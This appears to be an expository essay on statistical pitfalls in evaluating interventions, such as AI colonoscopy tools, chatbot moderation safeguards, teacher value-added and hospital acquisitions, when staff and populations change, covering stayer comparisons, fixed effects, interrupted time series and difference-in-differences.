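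The second study took place at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospital installed an AI tool in half of its endoscopy rooms and distributed patients equally between the rooms. To even out the remaining differences, the researchers paired patients from rooms with the tool with patients from rooms without it who had similar propensity scores. A patient's propensity score is the estimated probability, given characteristics such as age and sex, of ending up in a room with the tool. Matching on a single score avoids the empty strata that come from sorting by every characteristic at once. Of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy at the hospital during the study, 2,356 remained in each group after matching.

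*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, reports detection rates of 40.5% with the tool and 32.4% without it. To check for a loss of skill, the researchers tracked colonoscopies done without the tool over the three years, using a running score that compares each endoscopist group's results with an acceptable standard. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool was introduced continued to do well without it, and apparently improved. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues concluded that detection without the tool had not declined.

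Dividing patients between rooms is a good way to measure what the tool adds while it is on. It helps much less with measuring deskilling, because the same endoscopists worked in both kinds of room, so all had been exposed to the tool. The evidence on skill therefore comes from another comparison over time. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, endoscopists may gain skill over three years anyway, which could mask a loss caused by the tool.

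The matching may not have made the groups alike, either. Henry and East noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without the tool and 16 in the rooms with it, and suggested that the tool might distract them with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the tool to make much difference, and that unmeasured confounding was the likelier reason. If they are right, the two groups differed in something important that age, sex, the reason for the visit and the quality of bowel preparation did not capture. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 25, so chance could also explain it.

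The two studies' results may differ partly because they covered different periods. Endoscopists could become careless in the first three months with a tool and recover later, which would fit both results. The patient population in Poland changed abruptly when screening stopped, and nothing comparable appears in the account from Yokohama. The Polish study included 19 veteran endoscopists at four centres, while the Japanese study, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), included 53 endoscopists at a single hospital. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, mentions that the study team included developers of the tool.

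The Norwegian trial is closer to the Japanese result, but it contradicts the Polish one less clearly than it seems to. After the experienced doctors stopped using the tool, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). An 11% to 24% loss in the odds lies within both this interval and the Polish one, although the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues also measured performance after removing the tool, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. An effect that lasts only while people are still using the tool would therefore appear only in the Polish study.

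The fall in detection in Poland was probably not due to chance alone, and the recorded patient characteristics don't explain it. It is still unclear whether AI caused the fall, because the AI tools and the waiting-list patients arrived at almost the same time. A comparison with Polish centres that also lost their screening patients in January 2022, but had not introduced AI, could have shown how much detection fell because of the change in patients alone.

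## Separating the intervention from staff turnover

Suppose a company gives its moderators a tool that flags dangerous conversations, and in the same month half the moderators leave and new ones replace them. The safety metric is the share of dangerous conversations that the moderators miss. The company assigns conversations at random, so every moderator gets the same number and the same mix, and the same graders check the results in both periods.

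| Moderators | Share of the team | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | Half, in both periods | 8% | 8% |
| Leavers | Half, before | 12% | – |
| Joiners | Half, after | – | 6% |
| All | | 10% | 7% |

The overall miss rate fell by 3 points, although no one who stayed improved. The whole fall came from replacing half of the team, who missed 12%, with people who miss 6%.

The company would be wrong to announce that its tool cut missed cases by almost a third, but it can't conclude that the tool is useless, because the joiners have never worked without it. If they would miss 9% of cases without the tool, it lowers their miss rate by 3 percentage points and the team's by 1.5. The company could find out by switching the tool off for a random selection of the joiners' shifts. It could also have planned an overlap month.

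### Comparing only the stayers

The simplest way to remove the difference between leavers and joiners is to exclude both groups and compare the stayers with themselves, as the study of Polish endoscopists did. This comparison gives the intervention's effect on the stayers if, without the intervention, their results would have been the same in both periods. Learning, fatigue and selective departure can all break that assumption.

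Moderators usually get better with practice. If six more months of experience would have taken the stayers from 8% to 7% without the tool, their unchanged 8% means the tool made them 1 point worse. The company can look separately at moderators with several years' experience, who probably have less left to learn.

Fatigue works in the other direction. When half of a team leaves, the others have to train the newcomers and cover empty shifts. If fatigue alone would have raised the stayers' rate from 8% to 10%, but the rate stayed at 8%, the tool lowered it by 2 percentage points. A stayers-only comparison therefore doesn't remove the whole effect of turnover, because turnover can also change the results of the people who stay.

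Selective departure is harder to spot because it can distort the "before" figure. Suppose every moderator truly misses 10% of dangerous conversations, and each handled 100 of them before the change. Luck alone would spread their recorded rates around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company dismisses the half with the worst records, the rest will have an average recorded rate of about 7.6%. In the next period their average will return to about 10%, so a tool with no effect will seem to have made them 2.4 points worse. This is regression to the mean, and the company can avoid it by calculating the stayers' earlier rate from cases it did not use to decide whom to dismiss.

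People may also leave because of the intervention. If the moderators who find the tool useless resign and those who find it helpful stay, the stayers' improvement is real but larger than the original team's would have been.

### A separate term for each moderator

In practice, few companies assign conversations at random. Senior moderators often get the hardest ones, and a stayer may move to a different kind of work in the same month that the tool arrives. A regression can allow for this by giving each moderator and each type of case a separate term:

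expected miss rate = αᵢ + γₖ + θ × Afterₜ

Here αᵢ is the general level of moderator i, which economists call a fixed effect. γₖ is how much harder or easier cases of type k are than a reference type. Afterₜ is 0 before the intervention and 1 afterwards. θ is the change from before to after for the same moderator on the same type of case. It measures the intervention's effect only if nothing else changed for everyone at the same time, so learning and fatigue remain a problem.

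The regression needs some stayers. Without them, the company knows only that the leavers missed 12% and the joiners 6%. The joiners' own level could be 6% with θ at zero, 9% with the tool lowering it by 3 points, or 4% with the tool raising it by 2. All three possibilities fit the data perfectly. Statistical software often drops one of the terms in this situation and still reports an estimate.

The regression also needs moderators who have handled the same types of case. Suppose a stayer missed 4% of scams before the tool arrived, then moved to conversations about self-harm and missed 9% of those. Either the tool or the new type of case could have caused the 5-point rise. Before the tool arrived, a colleague who has since left missed 6% of scams and 14% of self-harm conversations, a gap of 8 points. If the gap is the same for the stayer, she would have missed 12% of self-harm conversations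 without the tool, so θ is −3 points.

That estimate assumes that miss rates differ between case types by a fixed number of percentage points. If they differ by a fixed ratio instead, the stayer would have missed 4% × 14/6 = 9.3% without the tool, which leaves almost no improvement to attribute to the tool. The estimate depends much less on this assumption when it is based on moderators who handle the same type of case before and after the change.

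Economists face this problem when they study wages. In 1999, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced a model with separate terms for workers and firms, to find out whether a firm pays well or employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) explains that economists can estimate the difference between two firms only if workers who change jobs link them, directly or through other firms. Firms linked this way form a connected set, a condition the paper attributes to Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002).

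For the moderators, each combination of case type and period corresponds to a firm. The leaver handled both self-harm conversations and scams before the tool, and the stayer handled scams before it and self-harm conversations after it. Together they connect self-harm conversations across the two periods, although neither moderator handled them in both. If the whole team leaves at once, no moderator has worked in both periods, and the regression can no longer separate the tool's effect from differences between staff.

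### When few staff overlap

A connected set can depend on very few movers. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) used wage records from one region where the average firm had fewer than three workers who had moved to or from another firm, and many firms probably had just one. Its method requires that each firm's effect can still be estimated after any single observation is removed, which excluded about half of the firms and 30% of the workers.

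If only one moderator stays, the estimate of θ depends entirely on her data. If she switches to night shifts in the month the tool arrives, the estimated effect of the tool will include any effect of the night shifts.

Having few links is less of a problem for θ than for some other estimates. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) explains that noise in the individual effects biases estimates of how much workers and firms each contribute to the variation in wages, because the noise does not average out in a variance. It tends to average out in the coefficient of another variable, and θ is such a coefficient. A small number of stayers therefore makes θ imprecise but need not bias it.

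For example, suppose each moderator's miss rate changes between the two periods for personal reasons, and these changes have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 25 stayers, the standard error of their average change is 3/√25 = 0.6 points. With two stayers, it is 3/√2 = 2.1 points, and the company couldn't distinguish a real improvement of 3 points from chance. Grading more conversations wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having so few people. The company should calculate the standard error from the stayers' individual changes, because treating every conversation as independent would understate it.

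Some methods can use data from weakly linked groups by pulling each person's estimated effect towards the overall average. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) describes the resulting bias as a tradeoff of this approach. For a company with no stayers, such a model would treat leavers and joiners as random draws from the same pool and attribute the full 6-point difference between them to the tool. In the opening example, which does have stayers, it would put θ somewhere between 0 and −3 points, depending on how much moderators differ from one another. Treating leavers and joiners this way is reasonable only if the company has grounds to think that joiners are no better than leavers on average, which is what is in doubt.

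### Teachers who change schools

Staff moves can also be useful evidence. If a moderator who usually misses 12% swaps places with one who usually misses 6%, the miss rate in each office should change by a predictable amount. If these predictions are accurate, a company can subtract the predicted staff effect from the observed change. Economists have tested this idea most thoroughly in schools and still disagree about the result.

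A teacher's "value-added" is an estimate of how much she raises her students' test scores, after allowing for their earlier scores and background. Critics worry that it partly reflects which students she gets, because parents may request certain teachers and schools may give disruptive children to the same teacher every year. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff 2013, revised and published in 2014) tested for this bias with New York City records on more than a million children.

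Chetty and his co-authors tested value-added using teachers who join or leave a school, or switch grades within it. If a teacher with high value-added leaves fourth grade, the next year's fourth-graders should score lower than the previous year's. They compared the change in average scores with the change in the teachers' average value-added, which they estimated from other years. A slope of 1 would mean scores change by exactly the predicted amount. They found a slope of 0.957, with a standard error of 0.034, and concluded that value-added predicts teachers' real effects with little or no bias.

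Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got a similar slope of 1.030. He then ran a placebo test, replacing the students' current scores with their scores from the year before they had these teachers. A new fifth-grade teacher can't change what her students scored in fourth grade, so the slope should have been zero. It was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021, because better-prepared students tended to arrive when better teachers did.

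Rothstein attributes most of this to missing classrooms rather than to good teachers moving to schools whose students were already improving. A teacher who appears in the data for just one year has no record in other years, so Chetty and his co-authors left her and her students out of their main analysis. Stronger teachers tend to get better-prepared students, so leaving out a strong teacher lowers both the average value-added and the average earlier score. When Rothstein put these classrooms back and assumed their teachers were average, the placebo slope fell to 0.092. After he also controlled for earlier scores, the main slope was 0.86. His preferred estimate is about 0.85.

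Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reject both the placebo test and the correction in their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. They argue that earlier scores can't serve as a placebo because value-added is calculated from earlier scores. Suppose a school's maths lessons happen to match the test unusually well in 1993. This raises the scores of that year's fourth-graders, who enter fifth grade the following year, and the estimated value-added of a fifth-grade teacher working at the school in 1993. If she leaves in 1994 and a newcomer replaces her, the next group of fifth-graders will have both lower earlier scores and a teacher with lower estimated value-added, even though the students are no less able. In New York, leaving out teachers who had switched grades within a school reduced the placebo slope from 0.171 to 0.031 and didn't significantly change the main slope.

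Chetty and his co-authors also object to treating the missing teachers as average. Teachers at the same school tend to be similar, so a weak teacher's replacement is often weak too. Treating the replacement as average therefore exaggerates the predicted improvement. In a simulation with no real bias, this assumption produced a slope of about 0.93. In the subset of New York schools and grades with no missing teachers, the slope was 0.990. Rothstein considers estimates from such subsets imprecise because they use less than a third of the data.

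The argument about shared test scores is convincing, but it can't explain another of Rothstein's results. He repeated the placebo test using only characteristics that an unusual test year couldn't affect, such as ethnicity and eligibility for free school meals, and still found a small slope of 0.035 (standard error 0.009). The slope fell to 0.001 when he included the missing classrooms. This supports his view that leaving them out matters, at least in North Carolina, but it doesn't show that treating their teachers as average is the right correction. Chetty and his co-authors found no such slope in New York when they used parents' income and similar characteristics.

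The two sides still disagree about whether earlier scores can reveal a flawed comparison, about what to do with staff who have no record, and about individual teachers. Rothstein estimates that evaluations based on value-added would misclassify about a quarter of teachers even in a best-case scenario. Chetty and his co-authors reply that their method was not designed to measure errors about individuals. The two sides are much closer on averages. If a company predicted that staff changes would lower its miss rate by 3 points, a slope of 0.86 would imply a real fall of 2.6 points, and a slope of 0.957 would imply a fall of 2.9. The choice of slope would change the company's estimate of the intervention's effect by about 0.3 points.

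A company that uses this method should check whether the cases changed when the staff did. It can again use the risk in each user's first message for this, but not an office's miss rate from the previous quarter, because that rate also feeds into the moderators' records. Some evidence suggests that records remain valid when people move. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, by Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, found that in Los Angeles a teacher's value-added at one school predicted their effect at another, even when the two schools had very different average scores.

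Most moderators who join have no record from before the intervention, which is the greater difficulty. A record made afterwards reflects both the moderator's skill and the effect of the tool. The method therefore works best for moderators who transfer from an office that doesn't have the tool yet.

### The yearly changeover of hospital trainees

Every summer, teaching hospitals replace many of their experienced trainee doctors with new ones. The academic calendar sets the date, so a hospital's recent results don't affect it. Doctors have long suspected that more patients die during this turnover, and in the United States they call this the July effect.

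Young, Ranji and colleagues (2011), in *July Effect*, reviewed 39 studies and concluded that deaths increase when new doctors start. Of the 11 higher-quality studies that counted deaths, 5 found a statistically significant increase, compared with 1 of the 16 lower-quality ones. The higher-quality studies were far larger, and nearly all adjusted for differences between patients and for trends over time. Fewer people die in summer than in winter, so a study that ignores season can miss a rise caused by new doctors.

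Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a later and larger review, *Reassessing the July Effect*. They found 113 studies published by the end of 2019, of which 92 reported no July effect. They also combined the results on deaths, which Young and colleagues had considered too varied to pool. The odds of dying early in the academic year were 1.01 times the odds later in the year (95% interval 0.98 to 1.05). Without the weakest studies, the figure was 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08).

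The pooled estimate is better evidence than a count of significant results, because a count ignores the size and precision of each study's estimate. The pooled estimate makes a large average effect unlikely, though a rise of a few per cent is still possible. Some groups may also fare worse than the average. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* notes that the studies that found more deaths often involved patients who needed complex care.

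These results don't show that turnover is harmless elsewhere. Senior doctors can catch a trainee's mistakes before a patient dies, whereas a chatbot moderator may work alone. The studies can't show how much supervision helps, because 28 of the 39 that Young and colleagues reviewed didn't report whether a senior doctor was in the hospital around the clock.

To make the changeover of doctors safer, England required newly qualified doctors from 2012 to spend at least four days shadowing the doctors they were about to replace. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* (Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin, 2021) examined 644,018 emergency admissions from 2003 to 2019. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because patients became older and sicker while death rates fell for many reasons other than shadowing. After adjustment for patients' characteristics,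 the odds of dying within a week fell by about 7% a year.

The researchers therefore compared patients admitted on the first Wednesday in August, when the new doctors start, with those admitted on the last Wednesday in July. The two groups were similar, and they were admitted so close together that long-term trends could barely affect the difference between them. Before the programme, the odds of death were 1.03 times as high for the August patients as for the July patients (95% interval 0.97 to 1.09). Afterwards, they were 1.06 times as high (0.98 to 1.14). The ratio between the two figures was 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13), so the programme had no detectable effect.

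Even if shadowing had removed the entire 3% excess, the ratio would have been about 0.97, well inside that interval, so an effect could hardly have been detected. The earlier study that prompted the programme found a 6% excess, with an interval that started at 1.00, so there may have been little or no harm to prevent.

### METR's experiments with software developers

The hospital trainees changed on a fixed date, regardless of what the hospitals did. An intervention can also affect who takes part in its evaluation, as METR (2026) reported. METR measured speed, not safety, but a safety tool could affect who joins its trial in the same way.

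METR wanted to know how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers, and whether the effect had changed during 2025. In both rounds of the experiment, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

| Round | Developers | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Original group | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
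| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second round include zero effect, so the tools' apparent change from slowing developers down to speeding them up within a year may not be real. The gap between returning and new developers is also small enough to be due to chance. The ten returning developers are stayers, but the 19% figure covers everyone in the first round. A proper stayers-only comparison would compare the ten developers' second-round result with their own first-round result.

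The participants and the tasks had changed as well as the tools. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR thinks the main reason was their high expectations of AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

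Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it in the same round, but it doesn't make one round's tasks comparable to another's. Suppose that in the first round AI shortened every task by 10%, and developers submitted all of their tasks. By the second round, better tools shorten 40% of tasks by half and the rest by 10% as before, so the average reduction is 26% if the tasks are equally long. If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, METR will measure 10% again and miss the increase, even though it randomises the remaining tasks correctly.

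After the random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the tasks that were taking longest, the average time without AI was too low, and AI looked less helpful than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It expects its second-round figures to understate the real benefit, since they leave out the people and tasks with the most to gain. That is plausible, but the developers' expectations are an uncertain guide because METR's earlier study found that their estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

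METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more developers to detect the same effect. METR could offer randomly chosen recruits the old rate to measure the effect of the pay cut. It could also randomly assign some tasks to the early-2025 tools, if they are still available, to compare old and new tools on the same pool of tasks.

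Moderators who rely on a safety tool might behave like the developers in METR's study and pass their hardest conversations to colleagues whenever the tool is off. The company can prevent this by assigning each conversation to a moderator before anyone knows whether the tool will be on, and counting the result under that moderator's name even if someone else takes over.

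## Using earlier trends and a comparison group

If a company kept no old conversations to regrade and its old moderators have all left, it may still have monthly figures from before the change and a region that never received the safeguard. The monthly figures show whether the metric was already rising or falling, and the other region shows how it changed over the same months without the safeguard. Campbell used both kinds of evidence before crediting Connecticut's speeding crackdown with any effect.

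### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is a run of regular measurements that starts well before an intervention and continues after it. Evaluators fit a straight line to the earlier measurements, extend it past the start date and compare the later measurements with the extension. They usually do this with a segmented regression:

expected rate in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Afterₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Afterₜ

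Here t₀ is the first month with the intervention, and Afterₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before the intervention. The level term, β₂, is the sudden jump at t₀. The slope term, β₃, is the change in the monthly trend.

Suppose the chatbot company's rate averaged 6.0% in the twelve months before the changes and 3.0% in the twelve months after, and that it was already falling by 0.1 points a month before the changes. The midpoints of the two periods are twelve months apart, so the old trend alone would have lowered the average by 1.2 points, to 4.8%. If the slope stayed the same, the regression estimates a level change of −1.8 points, whereas a plain before-and-after comparison gives −3.0. This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, which becomes less believable the further the trend is projected.

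The regression has four unknowns, so two months on each side will always fit it perfectly and leave nothing from which to judge the noise. More months help quickly. If monthly rates scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the typical 95% margin for the level change is:

| Months on each side | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±3.8 points |
| 6 | ±1.4 points |
| 12 | ±0.9 points |
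| 24 | ±0.6 points |

With three months of data on each side of the change, the company couldn't distinguish a 1.8-point drop from chance. With six months it could, but only if the months were independent of each other and the season made no difference. A full year on each side is a safer minimum because it covers every season both before and after the change. A second earlier year shows whether a seasonal pattern repeats.

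Neighbouring months also tend to have similar results, which makes the ordinary margin of error too narrow. In *Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide Intensive Care Unit Nurse Staffing*, Law, Stevens and colleagues (2018) used 24 months of death rates from before a Massachusetts staffing law took effect and 12 months from after. They found this similarity in their data and corrected for it.

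More months of data will not separate the effects of changes that began on the same date. If the company included a separate "After" variable for each of the safeguard, the new graders and the free tier, all three variables would be 0 before that date and 1 after it, so the regression could estimate only the sum of their effects.

If the new graders had started in March and the safeguard in June, the regression could include a separate level term for each. The estimates would still be rough, because the new graders would have worked without the safeguard for only three months.

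The shape of a change in the rate can suggest its cause but can't establish it. New graders should shift the rate immediately, while a free tier that gains users gradually should change the slope of the trend. A safeguard could do either, depending on how quickly users adapt to it.

### Launching after a bad month

Regression to the mean can produce a large false improvement when a company launches a safeguard after a bad month. Suppose the company launches one as soon as the latest month is the worst of the past twelve. If the true unsafe rate is always 6% and the company grades 500 conversations a month, random sampling variation alone gives the monthly rate a standard deviation of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or 1.06 percentage points. The measured rate will therefore probably fall the next month even if the safeguard does nothing.

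The highest of twelve such figures is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the launch follows a month with a recorded rate of about 7.7%. Chance is as likely to lower the next month's rate as to raise it, so that month's rate averages 6.0%. A safeguard that does nothing therefore appears to have cut the rate by 1.7 points, or more than a fifth.

Part of a bad month may be real and persist. If ρ is the fraction of a month's deviation that carries over to the next month, then

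expected next rate = 6.0% + ρ × (7.7% − 6.0%)

If ρ were 0.5, the next month would average about 6.9%, and the false improvement would shrink to about 0.9 points. Grading 5,000 conversations a month would also reduce the part due to sampling luck to about 0.5 points, but it wouldn't affect real but temporary swings in what users ask.

How much the earlier months help depends on how the company uses them. If the bad month was pure luck, comparing the later rate with the average of all twelve months removes the bias. That average is still 6.0% in this example because the worst month counts for only a twelfth of it. Dropping the bad month overcorrects slightly, since the other eleven average about 5.8%. A segmented regression removes only part of the bias. The bad month is the last one before the launch, where it tilts the fitted line most, so the line predicts about 6.5% for the next month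 and the useless safeguard still appears to lower the rate by about half a percentage point.

### Difference-in-differences

Now suppose the chatbot company has a second region, which got the same new graders and the same free tier but no safeguard. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in that region from the change in the region with the safeguard:

| Region | Before | After | Change in points | After ÷ before |
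|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 6.0% | 3.0% | −3.0 | 0.50 |
| Without it | 5.0% | 2.5% | −2.5 | 0.50 |
| Comparison of the two | | | −0.5 | 1.00 |

In percentage points, the safeguard improved the rate by 0.5. In relative terms it did nothing, because the rate halved in both regions.

The two answers differ because they assume different things about what would have happened without the intervention. The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both regions would otherwise have changed equally, either by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. The safeguard region would have fallen to 3.5% under the first version and 3.0% under the second. The two versions can't both be true when the regions start at different levels and both rates change.

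The relative scale seems more suitable here. If new graders miss a quarter of what their predecessors caught, a high rate falls by more points than a low one, but both fall by the same proportion. The relative result also agrees with the earlier analysis, in which regrading and standardisation accounted for the whole change. The company should choose the scale before it sees the results, because a manager who chooses afterwards can pick the one that shows a half-point improvement. To decide, it could check whether the two regions' rates moved by similar numbers of points or by similar proportions in earlier years. Better still, it could find a comparison region that also started near 6.0%, because the choice of scale would then hardly matter.

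The comparison also makes the estimate less precise, because it adds the sampling error of two more rates. If each of the four rates is based on 5,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the half-point improvement runs from an improvement of 1.6 points to a deterioration of 0.6.

Researchers can't observe whether the trends would have stayed parallel after the launch without the safeguard, so they usually check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. This check is worth doing, but two regions can move together for years and then separate for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, such as a news story that only one region's users read. If the series is short or noisy, the check may also miss trends that already differed. Evaluators can instead calculate how far the trends would have to diverge to overturn a result. This calculation is one of the methods for setting bounds.

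Unrecorded traits can also break the parallel trends assumption. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* that the assumption requires the influence of such traits to stay constant over time. Suppose one region has more users determined to get forbidden answers than another. When a new trick for fooling chatbots spreads, the first region's rate will rise more, even if the same people use the chatbot as before.

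Staff changes cancel out only if they have the same effect in both regions. If the company also hired better moderators only in the safeguard region, the estimate combines their effect with the safeguard's.

A comparison region does not remove regression to the mean either. If the company launched the safeguard in one region after its 7.7% month, while the other region had an ordinary month at its usual rate, the false improvement of 1.7 points would remain. Choosing a comparison region that had an equally bad month can be worse. If that region's usual rate is 4%, its rate will tend to fall by 3.7 points the next month, and the useless safeguard will seem to have raised the rate by 2 points.

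### When the two populations change differently

Suppose 9% of high-risk conversations and 1.5% of routine ones are unsafe in both regions and both periods, so the safeguard has no effect. In the safeguard region, high-risk conversations fall from 40% to 20% of the total, and the unsafe rate falls from 4.5% to 3.0%. In the comparison region, where the free tier is less popular, high-risk conversations fall only from 40% to 30%, and the unsafe rate falls from 4.5% to 3.75%. The difference-in-differences estimate of the safeguard's effect is therefore a 0.75-point improvement, because the comparison removes only half of the 1.5-point population effect.

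The company can fix this by making the comparison separately for each kind of conversation:

effect = R − Σ wₖ (rₖ + dₖ)

R is the later overall rate in the safeguard region, and wₖ is the share of kind k among that region's later conversations. rₖ is the earlier rate for that kind in the same region, and dₖ is the change for that kind in the comparison region. Assuming parallel trends within each kind, the sum is the rate that the safeguard region's later users would have had without the safeguard. Here the sum is 0.80 × 1.5% + 0.20 × 9% = 3.0%, which equals the observed rate, so the estimated effect is zero.

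The formula comes, in different notation, from *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2025). The paper explains that when the data cover different people in each period, widely used methods assume no compositional change, meaning that the share of cases in each group and the characteristics of those cases are the same before and after. This assumption lets evaluators pool the characteristics from both periods, which makes the estimate more precise. Sant'Anna and Xu cite research that used survey data from 1996 to 2002 to study how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger, richer and more educated than those who came online later, so some of the apparent fall in spending per user could reflect the arrival of people who would never have paid much for music.

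When the assumption is false, even a method that adjusts for the kind of conversation can go wrong. Sant'Anna and Xu derive the bias for one leading method of this type:

bias = average effect on the treated group's cases from both periods − average effect on its later cases

In the earlier example, a safeguard cuts only the high-risk rate, from 9% to 6%, which lowers the overall rate by 0.6 points for the later users. With equal samples from the two periods, high-risk conversations make up 30% of the pooled total instead of the later users' 20%, so the method gives an improvement of 0.9 points. If the safeguard had lowered both rates by the same number of points, the changed mix would have caused no bias.

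Sant'Anna and Xu's method weights the effects by the later population only. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, where the population's composition changed, the true effect was 4.31. The pooled method overestimated it by 4.43 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect in fewer than 1% of runs, compared with 95% of runs for Sant'Anna and Xu's method. When the composition did not change, both methods were accurate, but the intervals from Sant'Anna and Xu's method were about 36% wider.

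The price is not always so high. It depends on how much the effect varies between cases:

extra variance = (1 − p) / (pq) × variance of the effect within the treated group

In this formula, p is the proportion of observations from the later period and q is the proportion from the treated group. The result divided by the total number of observations is the amount added to the estimate's variance. If the chatbot company graded 20,000 conversations, split equally between regions and periods, and the safeguard helped 30% of them by 3 points and the rest not at all, this addition would widen the margin of error by far less than 1%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the rarity of unsafe conversations. A company that sorts conversations into only a few kinds therefore gains almost no precision by assuming an unchanged population.

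Sant'Anna and Xu also propose a test that compares the two estimates. A gap too large to be due to chance suggests that the composition changed in a way that affects the result. At the 5% level, the test found a significant gap in over 99% of simulations with a large change in composition and in 5.5% of those with none. Sant'Anna and Xu warn against using the test to choose which estimate to report, because the usual margins of error would then no longer hold. The test also uses only recorded characteristics, so it could miss an unrecorded change in the users that biases both estimates by the same amount.

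They applied the methods to data on bribes along trade routes between South Africa and Mozambique. Before a large tariff cut in 2008, traders paid bribes on about 80% of shipments in one sample, often to avoid the tariff. Products whose tariffs did not change served as the comparison group. The estimated reduction in the probability of a bribe was 27.5 percentage points assuming the mix of shipments stayed the same, and 30.7 points without that assumption. The test showed no significant difference between the two estimates.

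For another outcome, based on the bribe as a share of the shipment's value, the new method gave an effect about twice as large, but the test still didn't reject the assumption. Sant'Anna and Xu conclude that changes in composition were not a primary concern here. That is convincing for the probability of a bribe, where the estimates are close, but the data on the share of value may be too noisy to tell.

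New graders also complicate adjusting for the kind of conversation. The gap between the chatbot company's high-risk and routine rates was 10 points under the old graders and is 7.5 under the new ones, so a regression that assumes a constant gap will adjust by the wrong amount. Karim and Webb (2026), in *Good Controls Gone Bad*, show that standard methods often make this assumption implicitly. Parallel trends can still hold if the gap changes equally in both regions, which is likely when the same graders score both, but the regression still has to let the gap vary. Karim and Webb offer an estimator that lets it vary and also allows for a changing population. In their simulations, it remained unbiased when the population changed and the gap differed between regions, while the standard methods they tested were biased.

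### Private-equity hospital acquisitions

When a private equity firm buys a hospital, the staff, the patients and the way the hospital records its work can all change. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) used claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to study 51 acquired hospitals in the United States. It compared 662,095 stays at these hospitals with 4,160,720 stays at 259 similar hospitals that no private equity firm had bought, from up to three years before each purchase to three years after.

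The main outcome was harm that patients suffered during their stay, such as falls and infections. After the purchase, these harms rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays (95% interval 2.0 to 7.2), or 25%, relative to the comparison hospitals. Falls rose by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that carry drugs into a large vein) rose by 38%, although the acquired hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines, which implies roughly 64% more infections per line.

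The patients also changed. Relative to those at the comparison hospitals, they became 0.1 years younger on average, and the share also eligible for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, fell by 1.2%. A score based on their other illnesses barely changed. The acquired hospitals transferred more patients to other hospitals. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but deaths by 30 days after discharge did not differ from those in the comparison group.

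Kannan and colleagues suggest that younger, less poor patients and the extra transfers may together explain the fall in hospital deaths. The transfers look like the better explanation. A death after a transfer no longer counts as a death at the first hospital, whereas patients who arrived in better health should also have had fewer deaths by day 30. The age difference of about five weeks is also very small, though the patients may have differed in ways that the claims don't record.

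The same change in patients can't easily explain the rise in harms. Younger and less disadvantaged patients should fall less often and get fewer infections, so the recorded shift would have hidden some of the deterioration. Patients could account for the rise only if they had become frailer in some unrecorded way while appearing slightly healthier in the records.

More thorough recording is a better alternative explanation, since the hospitals themselves report the diagnoses. But Medicare pays a hospital less if it performs badly on these harms, and recording one can't raise the payment for a stay, so a new owner seeking revenue would have little reason to record more of them. Song said in an interview with The Hospitalist that such harms are less affected by changes in patient mix or coding than other measures of quality.

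Kannan and colleagues adjusted for broad types of illness rather than Medicare's detailed payment categories, because a complication during the stay can change a patient's category.
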